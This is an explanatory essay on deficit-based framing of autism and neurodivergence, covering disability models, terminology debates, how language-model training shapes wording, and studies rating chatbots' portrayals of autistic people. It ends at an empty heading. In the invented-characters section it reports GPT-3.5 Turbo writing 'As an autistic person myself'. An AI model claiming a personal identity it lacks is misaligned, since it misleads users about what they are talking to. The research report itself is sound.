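# Disability framing in language models: reducing deficit-based accounts of autism and other neurodivergent conditions

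## Neurodiversity, models of disability and how language models are trained

Autism is a lifelong condition of brain development that affects how people communicate, how they respond to sound, light and touch, and often how they cope with change. People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions such as "What is autism?" A clinical answer would be that autism spectrum disorder is a neurodevelopmental disorder involving persistent deficits in social communication, along with restricted and repetitive behaviour. An affirming answer would be that autism is a developmental disability and a natural human difference, so autistic people need acceptance and support rather than a cure.

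The clinical wording comes from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The CDC, the US public health agency, reproduces the manual's criteria on its website. The affirming wording summarises the positions of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an American organisation run by autistic people. The two answers differ on hardly any facts, and both allow that autistic people may have trouble in ordinary social life and need help with it. They differ on whether that trouble is a fault in the person and on what anyone should do about it. Health bodies also vary in how they describe autism. In *What is autism?*, last reviewed in May 2026, the NHS, the British health service, calls autism a difference in how the brain develops, gives "autism spectrum disorder" as the medical term for the diagnosis, and says that autism is not an illness.

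### The medical and social models of disability

The two answers rest on different accounts of what disability is. On the medical model, disabled people's disadvantages come from pathological states of their bodies or minds, and the obvious response is to correct those states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability*, hardly anyone defends this view explicitly, but health professionals and philosophers often adopt parts of it without noticing, whenever they overlook how a person's surroundings contribute to the disadvantage.

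The social model came out of British disability activism. In November 1975 the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), an organisation of disabled people, met the Disability Alliance, a federation of groups campaigning for better disability incomes. In the two organisations' published record of the meeting, *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), UPIAS declared that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". It separated impairment, which belongs to the body, from disability, which is the isolation and exclusion that society adds. UPIAS disagreed with the Alliance's focus on incomes because it regarded poverty as a symptom of exclusion and thought that a campaign about incomes alone would leave the cause untouched. The usual example of the social model is a wheelchair user outside a building that has steps and no ramp, who is disabled by the building's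 design.

Taken strictly, the social model holds that biology plays no part in causing disability. Dwyer (2022), in *The Neurodiversity Approach(es)*, repeats an objection from the sociologists Tom Shakespeare and Nicholas Watson that, if this were true, nobody would need to prevent injuries that impair people. Dwyer adds an example closer to autism, in which someone who struggles to plan and manage time may go on struggling even with scheduling apps and a helpful employer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that the British activists never denied the importance of impairment and only reserved the word "disability" for social exclusion. That reply keeps the model consistent, but the hardship that an impairment causes directly then needs its own name, and a fair description of someone's life has to mention both that hardship and social exclusion.

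Many writers have therefore settled on a middle position, in which disability results from an interaction between a person and their environment. The World Health Organization based its 2001 classification of functioning on this idea, and Dwyer recommends a version of it for autism. If an autistic employee cannot concentrate in a loud office, an adviser following the medical model would look for a way to reduce the employee's sensitivity to noise, while one following the strong social model would tell the employer to provide a quiet room. On Dwyer's view, either or both measures could be right, depending on what would most improve the employee's life and what the employee wants.

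Dwyer does rule out one aim, making people look typical for its own sake. Masking, or hiding autistic traits to pass as non-autistic, is associated with exhaustion, anxiety, depression and suicidality, although Dwyer acknowledges that the research does not establish which causes which.

Medical and social accounts of disability both start from disadvantage and differ on its source. In 2000, the disability scholars John Swain and Sally French questioned that starting point and set out an affirmative model, which describes disability as a different way of living, with advantages as well as disadvantages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this model leaves the question of causes open, so a person can take pride in a disability and still trace some of its difficulties to biology.

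### The neurodiversity idea

Neurodiversity means the variation among human minds, and also the view that conditions such as autism and ADHD are part of that variation rather than defects in themselves. A neurodivergent person has a mind that differs from the prevailing norm, and a neurotypical person has one that fits it. The idea took shape in the 1990s, largely among autistic people who had found one another online. *The neurodiversity concept was developed collectively* (Botha, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) traces its groundwork to the founding of Autism Network International in 1992 and Jim Sinclair's 1993 essay *Don't Mourn for Us*. By 1996 Tony Langdon, a member of an email list called Independent Living, was writing about the "neurological diversity of people". Langdon argued that atypical people bring perspectives that lead to new ideas, and that society at large needed much of the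 "curing". The journalist Harvey Blume brought the idea into print in 1997 and used the word "neurodiversity" in 1998, the year Judy Singer, a sociology student, wrote a thesis about the same online community.

Credit for the term "neurodiversity" is still disputed. For years many writers, including Dwyer, said Singer coined it. Botha and colleagues call that history an error and credit the community as a whole. In *Revealed*, a blog post replying to their letter, Singer (2024) calls the letter a libel and insists on having coined the term. Martijn Dekker, who founded the email list, was milder in an interview with The 19th (2024), an American news outlet, and called Singer the first to bring the idea into academia. Singer's claim and that of Botha and colleagues are more compatible than their tone suggests. Dekker's archive shows that the concept was in circulation before Singer's thesis,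 but not who first shortened the phrase to a single word, and Botha and colleagues concede that nobody may ever know.

In 1998 the autistic activist Laura Tisoncik launched the Institute for the Study of the Neurologically Typical, a spoof website that described neurotypical people in the language of a diagnostic manual. According to Dwyer, the site called a child's habit of waving bye-bye "constant or mindless imitation" and treated the wish for friends as an obsessive interest. Visitors read that as many as 96% of people might have the condition and that no cure was known. The joke works because the behaviour is real and only the vocabulary has changed, which suggests that words such as "deficit" and "restricted" express a judgement as well as describing behaviour.

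Most supporters of neurodiversity do not deny that autism is a disability, although critics often take the term to mean that autism is merely a difference. In *Neurodiversity*, den Houting (2019), an autistic researcher, agrees with critics that autistic people are very often disabled, and describes advocates as campaigning for both services and acceptance. One of ASAN's position statements is headed "Autism is a Disability". *Clearing Up Some Misconceptions about Neurodiversity*, in Scientific American, claims that few advocates, if any, deny that autism involves impairments. Supporters contest the word "disorder" and the goal of a cure. Dwyer admits that some advocates take more radical positions, which helps explain why the misreading persists.

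The psychologist Uta Frith, who began studying autism in 1966, argues in *Autism spectrum disorder* (2026) that advocates cannot logically deny that autism is a disorder while using a disorder-based diagnosis to claim rights and accommodations. But schools, employers and benefit offices ask for a diagnosis, and a person can provide one without accepting the theory behind it. Frith's claim that the neurodiversity framework fits people diagnosed late in life far better than those diagnosed in early childhood is harder to answer. She adds that talk of autism as a superpower upsets the parents of profoundly autistic people. Dwyer partly agrees, acknowledging that a person who understands neither speech nor sign would be disabled in almost any environment. Yet many of the supports that help such a person most, including communication devices and assistance with daily living, work by changing the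 surroundings, so there is still reason to look beyond the individual when needs are high.

The boundaries of neurodiversity are even less clear outside autism. Advocates have extended the idea to ADHD, dyslexia, stuttering and some mental health conditions, but how it applies depends on the condition. Dwyer accepts stimulant medication for ADHD as consistent with a neurodiversity approach, and notes that some autistic people want to be rid of their anxiety but don't want their autism treated. Anorexia is a harder case because it can be dangerous even to someone who embraces it.

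### "Autistic person" and "person with autism"

Part of the disagreement shows up in grammar. Person-first language puts the noun before the diagnosis ("person with autism"), and identity-first language does the reverse ("autistic person"). The OECD explains in its *Note on language* that it writes "a child with autism" to place the person at the centre. ASAN rejects this reasoning because it sees autism as part of who someone is, and thinks that separating the two implies autism is something frightening. More autistic adults seem to favour identity-first wording, though official usage is mixed, and WHO's fact sheet *Autism* (2025) uses both forms. Word order does not settle the framing, since a sentence like "Autistic people fail at friendship" is identity-first but still presents autistic people as deficient.

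### Diagnosis and the range of support needs

No biological marker identifies autism. Clinicians rely mainly on what parents or caregivers report about a child's development and on how the child behaves when observed, and the CDC advises against basing a diagnosis on any single tool. Under the DSM-5, clinicians must find persistent deficits in all three of social and emotional give-and-take, nonverbal communication, and relationships. They must also find at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and strong or weak reactions to sensory input. They then grade severity on three levels, from "requires support" to "requires very substantial support". It is hard to describe these criteria accurately without the word "deficit", because the manual uses it to define the diagnosis.

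WHO estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide were autistic in 2021. The people who meet the criteria differ widely. Some live independently, while others need lifelong care, and intellectual ability ranges from profound impairment to well above average. Epilepsy, depression, anxiety and ADHD often accompany autism. Abilities also vary within one person, and den Houting describes autistic people who can manage a task one day and not the next. This variation is one reason many advocates object to the labels "high-functioning" and "low-functioning".

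The diagnosis of autism has widened since it entered the DSM in 1980. Asperger's disorder became a separate diagnosis in 1994, for people with good language and no intellectual impairment, and the DSM-5 later merged it into a single autism spectrum. People with an intellectual disability have since become a minority of those diagnosed, and Frith now wants to split the spectrum up again. Under the current definition, a sentence that begins "Autistic people are" has to be true of both an office worker who was diagnosed at forty and an adult who does not speak and needs help with every meal.

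### How a language model acquires its way of speaking

How a language model describes autism depends on several rounds of training and on the instructions that accompany each conversation. The rounds overlap and the details differ between developers, but the overall process is similar across the industry.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, much of it from the web. The developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights to raise the probability of the token that did. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This objective does not distinguish true statements from false ones, or respectful phrases from contemptuous ones. The network picks up framings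 according to how often they occur. If "deficits" follows "people with autism have" more often than "differences" does in the training text, the network will give "deficits" the higher probability. Vocabulary also varies with setting, so a question phrased in a clinician's terms tends to produce a clinician's answer, and one phrased like a post on an autistic forum may produce a different one.

After pretraining, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on sample requests paired with good answers, written by hired writers or an earlier language model. These samples are few compared with the pretraining text, but they set the form of later answers and pass on the writers' habits. If the writers answer every health question with a definition, a list of symptoms and a list of treatments, the model will tend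 to use the same outline for autism. A heading such as "Treatments" then implies that autism is something to treat, even if the text below it is polite.

In preference tuning, human judges or another language model compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these judgements to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the marked pairs without a separate scoring network. Both methods train the model to produce the kind of answers the judges prefer. A judge who finds clinical vocabulary authoritative will favour answers that use it, while one anxious not to offend may prefer a cheerful answer that leaves out the help a person needs. This can happen even if neither judge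 has a view about disability, since the instructions may ask only which answer is more helpful.

Developers also write documents describing how they want their systems to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents can guide the people who write training examples, and a developer can have a language model grade answers against them. A general rule in such a document can affect how a model frames autism, even if nobody wrote the rule with autism in mind. If autism is treated as a health question, a rule to follow medical consensus on such questions makes the answer more likely to follow the DSM. A rule about respect for social groups might lead to quite different wording in response to the same request.

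The last influence on framing comes after training, when a company builds a product on a language model. The company can begin every conversation with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally do not see. If a tutoring company's prompt refers to "children who suffer from dyslexia", that phrase is likely to affect the wording of the feedback its pupils receive. A system prompt is the easiest place to change a framing, because the company only has to edit a sentence. However, the edit does not change the model's weights, so it has to counteract whatever wording the model already tends to produce, and it does not affect other products built on the same model.

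## What makes a framing deficit-based

To say that someone has a deficit is to claim both that they lack something and that they ought to have it. *The Deficit View and Its Critics* (Dinishak, 2016) separates these two claims. A study can establish that an autistic person makes little eye contact, but not that people ought to make eye contact, because that depends on a standard somebody has chosen. Dinishak, a philosopher, thinks autism researchers often treat a lack as a deficit without noticing that they have applied a standard.

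A framing is deficit-based when it presents a condition chiefly as a lack or defect measured against a norm, beyond what the question or the facts require. One mention of a difficulty in a longer answer does not make the framing deficit-based. An answer needs to describe deficits if someone asks how doctors diagnose autism, but not if they want a birthday present for an autistic nephew.

The definition is wider than Dinishak's in one respect. Strictly, a deficit is an absence. A strong reaction to noise is an excess, which Dinishak would call a pathology but not a deficit. The word "defect" covers both absences and excesses, since "lacks flexibility" and "obsessive interests" both describe a person by comparison with a norm.

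The definition above is also milder than some critics would like. Dinishak notes that critics of the "deficit view" often leave it unclear whether they object to how people currently use deficit descriptions or to the very idea of them. The definition reflects only the first objection, so it still allows talk of deficits where a question calls for it.

An answer can be deficit-based even if every sentence in it is true. Dinishak distinguishes a specific hypothesis, such as the claim that autistic people lack a "theory of mind" (the ability to infer what others think and feel), from a general outlook that shapes what a writer notices. Evidence can refute the hypothesis, but the outlook may remain however many of the writer's claims are corrected. If someone asks what autistic people are like and gets eight true statements about difficulties and nothing else, fact-checking them will not reveal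 the problem.

### Mere difference and bad difference

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), offers a way to separate the factual part of a description from the evaluative part. On a bad-difference view, disability by itself makes a person worse off, even in a society free of prejudice and barriers. On a mere-difference view, which Barnes defends, disability makes a person unlike most people but not, by itself, worse off. The mere-difference view allows that a disability can bring hardship and make some people's lives worse. It denies only that disability in general makes people worse off by itself. Barnes argues for this view in the case of physical disability, so applying it to autism requires further argument.

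An autistic man called Marcus might not speak, and might struggle to see a doctor because his surgery takes bookings only by telephone. People on both sides of Barnes's distinction can accept both of these as facts. They disagree about whether Marcus is worse off for being autistic, which involves a judgement about what makes a life go well and a guess about how he would fare in a society nobody has seen. Deficit-based framing tends to present the claim that he is worse off as though it were a third fact. A writer can avoid this without taking Barnes's side by stating only the first two.

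### Faults that resemble it

An account can state an impairment without being deficit-based. It can also cite diagnostic criteria, provided the reader can tell whose judgement the criteria express. *Mindshift in autism* (McVey, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes clinicians who favour neurodiversity but still need the DSM to make a diagnosis. They keep its more stigmatising wording to a minimum in their reports and explain to families why they include any of it, for instance because an insurer requires it.

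Stereotyping means attributing a trait to a whole group, and the trait may be flattering. In *A mixed method comparison of stigma toward autism and schizophrenia* (2023), many of the American students surveyed believed that features such as savant syndrome, an exceptional talent in one narrow area, were core characteristics of the conditions they were asked about. That belief is false but not deficit-based. In practice, stereotypes are often deficit-based too. *Should We Continue to Tell Autistic People that Their Brains are Different?* cites research in which eight of the ten stereotypes that non-autistic adults most associated with autism were negative, including awkwardness and a difficult personality.

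Pity is a feeling towards a person, and it can accompany an account that blames only society for the person's difficulties. Inspirational praise congratulates a disabled person for something ordinary, such as holding a job, which reveals low expectations without mentioning any deficit. Slurs express contempt and need not describe anything. A word filter will catch many slurs but miss deficit-based framing, which mostly uses respectable clinical vocabulary. Erasure, the opposite fault, leaves out the disability or the difficulties it causes. A developer who trains a model only against deficit-based framing may well make erasure more common.

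### Eight test sentences

| Sentence | Deficit-based? | A wording that keeps the facts |
|---|---|---|
| "Marcus cannot speak." | No, if it is true and relevant | "Marcus does not speak. He types on a tablet." |
| "A DSM-5 diagnosis requires persistent deficits in social communication." | No | No change needed |
| "She bangs her head hard enough to cause concussion." | No | No change needed |
| "He suffers from autism." | Usually | "He is autistic", with whatever distresses him named separately |
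| "She is high-functioning." | Yes | "She lives alone and needs help with paperwork." |
| "Autistic people avoid eye contact because people don't interest them." | Yes | "Many autistic people make less eye contact, and some find it overwhelming." |
| "Autistic people lack empathy." | Yes | "Autistic and non-autistic people often misread one another." |
| "Autism is a superpower." | No, but it is inaccurate | "Some autistic people are unusually good at noticing detail." |

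Saying that Marcus "cannot speak" reports an impairment that a carer or doctor may need to know about. The same words would be deficit-based in feedback on a poem he had written, where nobody had asked about his speech. "Cannot" is also a stronger claim than "does not", which matters for people who can speak on some days but not on others.

Saying that someone "suffers from autism" asserts that the person is in distress and that autism is the cause. Dinishak points out that many autistic people do not experience autism as suffering, and that many parents find the phrase misleading about their children. It is a mistake for a model to infer distress from the diagnosis alone, but if a user writes "I suffer from my autism", repeating the verb is faithful to the user's account.

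The label "high-functioning" ranks people by how close they come to a norm, even though it sounds like a compliment. It gives no information about what they can do. *Avoiding Ableist Language* (Bottema-Beutel, Kapp and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which autistic children's everyday skills did not correlate with their measured intelligence. It adds that autistic people without an intellectual disability more often lose services after leaving school. The label can therefore lead a school or an agency to withhold help from someone who needs it, while "low-functioning" leads people to underestimate what someone can do.

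The sentence about eye contact combines a finding with a guess. Dinishak describes a 2002 experiment by Klin and colleagues, who tracked where people looked during an emotional film scene and found that autistic viewers spent more time on the actors' mouths than on their eyes. Many researchers attributed such results to a lack of interest in people, but another explanation is that eye contact may be too intense. Some studies have found that autistic people have stronger skin responses to a direct gaze, and more activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. The autistic writer Donna Williams described finding faces overwhelming and developing three separate ways of not looking at them. This evidence doesn't prove that the second explanation is right for everyone, but it is enough to make "because people don't interest them" an unsupported addition to the finding.

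On Dinishak's analysis, "Autistic people lack empathy" is the most damaging sentence in the table, because scientists and popular writers also present empathy as a fundamental human trait. A reader who believes both claims will conclude that autistic people are less than fully human. The sentence also blames autistic people alone for a mutual difficulty. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues point to what autistic scholars call the double empathy problem, in which non-autistic people have just as much trouble understanding autistic people as autistic people have understanding them.

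"Autism is a superpower" is not a deficit-based claim, because it describes no lack, but it is false. In Barnes's terms, it presents autism as a good difference, a view with no better grounds than the view that autism is a bad difference. It effectively erases autistic people who need help with every meal, which is presumably why, as Frith reported, it upsets the parents of profoundly autistic people.

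### The argument for reducing it

The argument for reducing deficit-based framing in language models rests on three premises: the framing misdescribes people, it adds to stigma, and a widely used model spreads it. If all three are true, a developer has reason to reduce it wherever doing so does not sacrifice something more important, such as information a person needs.

Specific cases give the misdescription premise good support. Dinishak quotes the autism researcher Laurent Mottron, who observed that brain-imaging researchers called differences in autistic people's cortex a deficit whether it was thicker or thinner than expected. If a result in either direction counts as a deficit, the word reflects the diagnosis, not the measurement. Mottron also noticed that when autistic children outperform others on part of an intelligence test, researchers sometimes explain the result as a by-product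 of another weakness, and nobody describes the children who scored lower as having a deficit.

A similar problem arises with schizophrenia. Dinishak draws on the psychologist Louis Sass, who objected to treating "flat affect", a lack of visible emotion, as a simple absence of feeling. People who show little emotion may feel it intensely, so a clinician who records only what is missing may misunderstand their experience. Neither Sass's example nor Mottron's shows that every deficit claim is false. Dinishak rejects only "purely" deficit-based accounts and accepts that a fuller explanation may include some deficits.

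The stigma premise is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that wording changes attitudes rather than just reflecting them. The clearest experiments come from medicine. *Words Matter*, a paper on training health workers, describes a 2018 study in which Goddu and colleagues randomly assigned medical students and junior doctors to read different versions of a case description of a patient with sickle cell disease. Those who read a version with biased language thought worse of the patient and were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers. *When Words Shape Care*, a similar training paper, reports that the biased version called the patient a "sickler". It also cites a study in which mental health professionals were more likely to judge a patient's character and recommend punitive measures when the description said "substance abuser" than when it said the person had a substance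 use disorder.

These results show that a few words can change what professionals decide about a patient. However, "sickler" and "abuser" are closer to slurs than to the clinical vocabulary of autism, so the results apply to a phrase like "social deficits" only by analogy.

A euphemism for disability can create a worse impression than the plain word. In *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism*, Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues (2016) asked 530 American adults to imagine choosing a roommate, a pupil or a colleague, and to rank four candidates. The researchers varied the description of one candidate, who had "special needs", "a disability", a named condition such as blindness, or no label. Participants viewed people with "special needs" more negatively than people with "a disability" or a named condition. Those with a personal connection to disability, such as parents of disabled children,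 did not respond any better to the euphemism than to the plain word.

*A mixed method comparison of stigma toward autism and schizophrenia* randomly assigned 533 students at a Texas university to one of eight labels, including "autistic person", "person with autism" and "person with a clinical diagnosis". Scores on three stigma questionnaires did not differ significantly among the four autism labels. The condition named did affect prejudice scores, which averaged 22.10 for the autism labels and 21.27 for the general clinical labels on a scale from 18 to 36, a statistically significant difference. With only 269 students spread over the four autism labels, the study could have missed a small effect of word order, and the items on its prejudice scale agreed poorly with one another. It also did not compare a deficit-based description of autism with an affirming one, which is the comparison most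 needed to test the stigma premise.

*Whose Expertise Is It?* surveyed autistic and non-autistic people and found less stigma among those who knew more about autism and had less interest in making autistic people seem normal. This correlation fits the stigma premise, but it would fit equally well if people who already respect autistic people reject deficit-based accounts. Overall, the research supports a modest version of the premise. Derogatory wording can worsen how people treat a patient. Ordinary clinical deficit language plausibly affects attitudes to autism too, but this has been tested less well.

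The premise that language models spread deficit-based framing starts with the text they learn from. *Autism research is in crisis* reports that about 60% of the autism researchers it studied used language about autistic people that it classed as dehumanising, objectifying or stigmatising. *The relationship between newspaper reading preferences and attitudes towards autism* (Dickinson and Karaminis, 2025) describes British tabloids and right-leaning papers in particular as often perpetuating negative stereotypes. A model trained on such text can repeat its framing to parents, teachers, employers and autistic people, though this won't necessarily influence them. The vignette experiments measured reactions to a single description of a stranger, and a chatbot's answer might have less effect, or more if the user trusts it as an authority.

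### The dispute over language in autism research

Autism researchers have argued over whether avoiding deficit-based wording would make their work less accurate. In 2021, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues argued for avoiding it. They define ableist language as language that assumes disabled people are inferior to non-disabled people, and they hold that writers can use it without believing this. They worry that research language reaches the public and affects how people treat autistic people. For example, if researchers present their findings as evidence that autistic people are "emotionless", autistic people may find it harder to form relationships.

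"Avoiding Ableist Language: Suggestions for Autism Researchers" gives seven questions for checking a draft. One is whether the writer would use the same words in conversation with an autistic person, and another is whether the draft unnecessarily describes educational support in medical terms. The paper also suggests replacements, such as "increased likelihood of autism" for "at risk" and "co-occurring" for "comorbid". Some of its objections are to whole lines of reasoning, such as calculating what autistic people cost taxpayers. It does not present its suggestions as fixed rules, and it notes that whether a term is ableist depends on how and where someone uses it.

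They answer the worry about accuracy by arguing that the traditional terms are often vaguer. "Challenging behaviour" doesn't specify what the behaviour is or who finds it challenging. "Severe" might refer to an intellectual disability, limited language or a need for constant support, which do not always occur together. This is their best argument, because even a researcher who doesn't care about stigma has reason to accept it. They are less convincing when they say that no choice of words is neutral, since they also recommend some terms as "more neutral" than others. They need only the weaker claim that some words carry more judgement than others.

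In *A Full Semantic Toolbox for Autism Research*, Singer, Lutz and colleagues (2022) objected to the new recommendations. The lead author is Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation, not Judy Singer, who is involved in the dispute over the word "neurodiversity". Three of the four authors sit on the board of the National Council on Severe Autism, including Jill Escher, who has two children with nonverbal autism. They argue that only part of the autism community drew up the recommendations, that critics call words ableist without considering context, and that general terms such as "difference" are too imprecise to describe everyone on the spectrum. They regard the recommendations as censorship that is already having a chilling effect on research and clinical practice.

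Singer and colleagues' most memorable example is that some autistic people bang their heads so hard and so often that they get concussions. The example appears in *Language in Autism Research*, an editorial by Amaral (2022), the editor of the journal that published their commentary. Singer and colleagues think that calling this behaviour a mere difference trivialises it and could reduce support for the people who need it most. They are right about the word "difference". But Bottema-Beutel and colleagues had recommended replacing "challenging behaviour" with a specific description, such as "self-injurious", so their advice would not stop anyone from writing about head-banging or its consequences.

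The objection about representation is stronger. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys of preferred language drew mostly on white English speakers, and that it is unclear whether the results hold for autistic people who have great difficulty with written communication. They reply that people who do not speak also take part in the neurodiversity movement, and that many caregivers support it. This shows that the movement is broader than its critics suppose, but not what people who have no effective way to communicate would prefer.

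In *Anti‐ableist language is fully compatible with high‐quality autism research*, a published reply signed by nearly seventy people, Natri, Abubakare and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers do not have to choose between the two. Five of the signatories and the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher defended the same position at length later that year in *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* (Bottema-Beutel, Kapp and colleagues, 2023), arguing that ableist assumptions have repeatedly led autism researchers to wrong conclusions. Mid-century psychiatrists blamed autism on cold mothers, a theory that later research refuted. Leo Kanner, who first described autism as a distinct condition, dismissed echolalia, the repetition of other people's speech, as conversationally worthless. Researchers who later studied it in conversations found that children used it to agree with someone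 or to change the subject.

The history shows that assuming a deficit can stop researchers from looking further, as it did with echolalia. But the paper collects failures and has no comparison group of theories built on different assumptions, so it does not show that deficit hypotheses fail more often than others. The cold-mother theory is a weaker example than echolalia because much of its harm came from contempt for mothers, which the paper describes as misogynistic.

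Even when both sides agree to describe behaviour specifically, they disagree about summary words such as "disorder" and "severe". For an account of one person, the specific description is nearly always better, because it gives a teacher or carer something to act on. But a researcher recruiting for a trial or a charity asking for funds needs a name for a group, and a list of individual traits can't replace it. This need is part of what drives the separate dispute over the term "profound autism". Many people outside research may care less about the terms. In *Exploring an e-learning community's response to the language and terminology use*, Lei, Jones and Brosnan (2021) concluded from a discussion among 803 people taking online courses about autism that wording may matter less as long as a person's difficulties are clearly acknowledged and others adapt to them. However, only 37 of the participants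 identified themselves as autistic self-advocates, and more than half were professionals.

Amaral asks the journal's authors to write respectfully but declines to impose a vocabulary. The editorial recommends some substitutions, including "nonautistic" for "healthy" when describing a comparison group and "co-occurring" for "comorbid". Those changes lose no information. Amaral is more cautious about replacing "disorder" with "disability", saying that it "might often" be appropriate. The caution makes sense because that substitution changes both the tone and the claim about where the problem lies.

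## How language models portray autistic and other disabled people

Researchers have measured how language models portray disabled people by testing which words the models associate with disability, rating chatbots' answers to ordinary questions, and asking for stories about invented people. These methods detect different faults, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. The newest models the researchers tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in the spring of 2025, so the results may not hold for chatbots in use in December 2026.

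### Word associations

A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, uses cosines to check whether one group of words is closer to unpleasant words than another group is.

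Take a set A of unpleasant words and a set B of pleasant ones. The association of a single word w is its average similarity to the unpleasant words minus its average similarity to the pleasant ones:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

To compare two groups of words, X and Y, the test takes the difference between their average associations and divides it by the standard deviation of all the associations:

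d = [mean of s(x) over X − mean of s(y) over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y combined

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose A contains "danger" and "threat" and B contains "safety" and "calm". If "autism" has an average similarity of 0.28 to the words in A and 0.16 to those in B, its association is the difference, 0.12. Suppose also that "ADHD" scores 0.08 and two comparison words, "tall" and "left-handed", score −0.02 and 0.02. "Autism" and "ADHD" then average 0.10, and the comparison words average 0. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.062, so d is about 1.6. A d of 0 would mean that neither group was closer to danger.

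Brandsen and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, tested 11 encoders, which are language models that turn text into vectors but do not write answers. They measured how strongly the encoders associated words for autism, ADHD, schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder with words for danger, disease, badness and other negative ideas, and found generally high levels of bias on average across the encoders. Words for autism had a negative average association with words for honesty, although many people consider honesty a common strength of autistic people. In a second test, which compared whole sentences, "I have autism" and "I have epilepsy" had stronger negative associations than "I am a bank robber".

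It is hard to know what caused the bank robber result. A model may associate "autism" with "disease" if medical articles often mention both, including articles that explain why autism is not a disease. "I have epilepsy" also sounds like something a patient would tell a doctor, whereas being a bank robber doesn't imply illness. The honesty result is harder to explain this way, although clinical terms may be rare in writing about people's characters. An association test also cannot predict what a chatbot will write, because fine-tuning and preference tuning can change a chatbot's answers while leaving many of the associations from pretraining in place.

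### Answers to caregivers' questions

Two studies examined how chatbots answer parents' questions about autism. In *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use*, Rakap, Gulboy and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4, Gemini 2.0 and Microsoft Copilot 44 common caregiver questions. They collected the answers in May 2025, in English from the United States, England and Türkiye, and in Turkish from Türkiye. Four researchers rated the wording of each answer as mainly medical, mixed, or mainly neurodiversity-affirming.

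Between 57% and 77% of the answers were mainly medical, depending on the chatbot, country and language. At most 2% were mainly affirming, and the rest were mixed. In Türkiye, ChatGPT and Copilot gave mainly medical answers more often in Turkish than in English (71% versus 64% for ChatGPT, and 77% versus 68% for Copilot), while Gemini's share was 66% in both languages.

The same answers scored well on accuracy. For questions in English, average scores ranged from 3.63 to 3.97 out of 4 on a measure that combined correctness, clarity and conciseness.

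Some of the medical wording was probably appropriate, since more than a third of the questions were about diagnosis, risk factors and causes. Other questions were about school, daily routines and learning new skills, where medical wording would be a clearer fault. Rakap and colleagues compare the wording by country and language but not by topic, so their percentages do not show how often the chatbots used medical language when the question didn't call for it.

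Akhund, Alsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers*, reported less pathologising wording. The study was published in July 2026 but tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in April and May 2025. Three specialists rated the models' answers to 24 questions on a scale from 1 (pathologising) to 3 (mainly affirming). The averages were 2.12 for Gemini, 2.14 for ChatGPT and 2.21 for DeepSeek, so a typical answer mixed pathologising and affirming wording. If Rakap and colleagues' three categories are numbered the same way, ChatGPT's answers from the United States average about 1.4.

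The gap probably arises because the two teams defined the lowest rating, 1, differently. Rakap and colleagues gave it to any answer in mainly medical language. Akhund and colleagues reserved it for pathologising language, giving "suffering from autism", "cure" and "abnormal" as examples. An answer that politely listed the diagnostic criteria could therefore get a 1 from the first team and a middling rating from the second.

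The prompts differed as well. Akhund and colleagues told each chatbot that the parents had a child "possibly suffering from autism", and they acknowledge that this phrase may have led to more medical wording. But such wording would have lowered the scores, so the phrase can't explain why they were higher than in the other study. Neither team found a chatbot that wrote mainly affirming answers, but the two teams would disagree about how many of the answers deserve criticism.

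### Invented characters

Park, Min and colleagues (2025), in *As an Autistic Person Myself*, used fiction to study what GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, adds to a character when it makes that character autistic. A story about an invented person does not need the clinical vocabulary that a question about autism invites. In each of 800 trials, they asked the model for three people living in a small virtual town, then asked which of the three should be autistic, why, and how that person's description should change.

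In the 400 trials that offered both men and women, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a man 376 times, or 94%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Across all 800 trials, it chose a man 576 times, or 72%, which Park and colleagues note is close to recent estimates of the proportion of men among autistic people. That resemblance is misleading because 200 of the trials offered only women and 200 offered only men. The model also chose people in technical jobs, such as software engineers, more often than graphic designers or marketing managers.

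The written explanations combined support for inclusion with low expectations. One proposed making an introverted man "more socially awkward" once he was autistic. Another gave an autistic character trouble with social cues and added that he "makes up for it with his friendly and approachable nature". Several praised diversity and representation, and some began "As an autistic person myself". Park and colleagues call this combination a "bias paradox", a term they adapt from feminist philosophy. They think it arises because training text mostly treats autism as a deficit, while developers' later adjustments push the model towards inclusive language.

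The experiment makes stereotyping hard to avoid, since a model that must decide which of three strangers is autistic has little other information to use. The descriptions are better evidence than the choices, but Park and colleagues sometimes interpret them harshly. They reasonably object that the word "still" in "With proper support and accommodations, Tom could still thrive" suggests that he would otherwise fail. They also object to the frequent mention of support because they think it makes autistic people seem less capable, yet support is one of the main things autistic advocates campaign for.

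### Blame for misunderstandings

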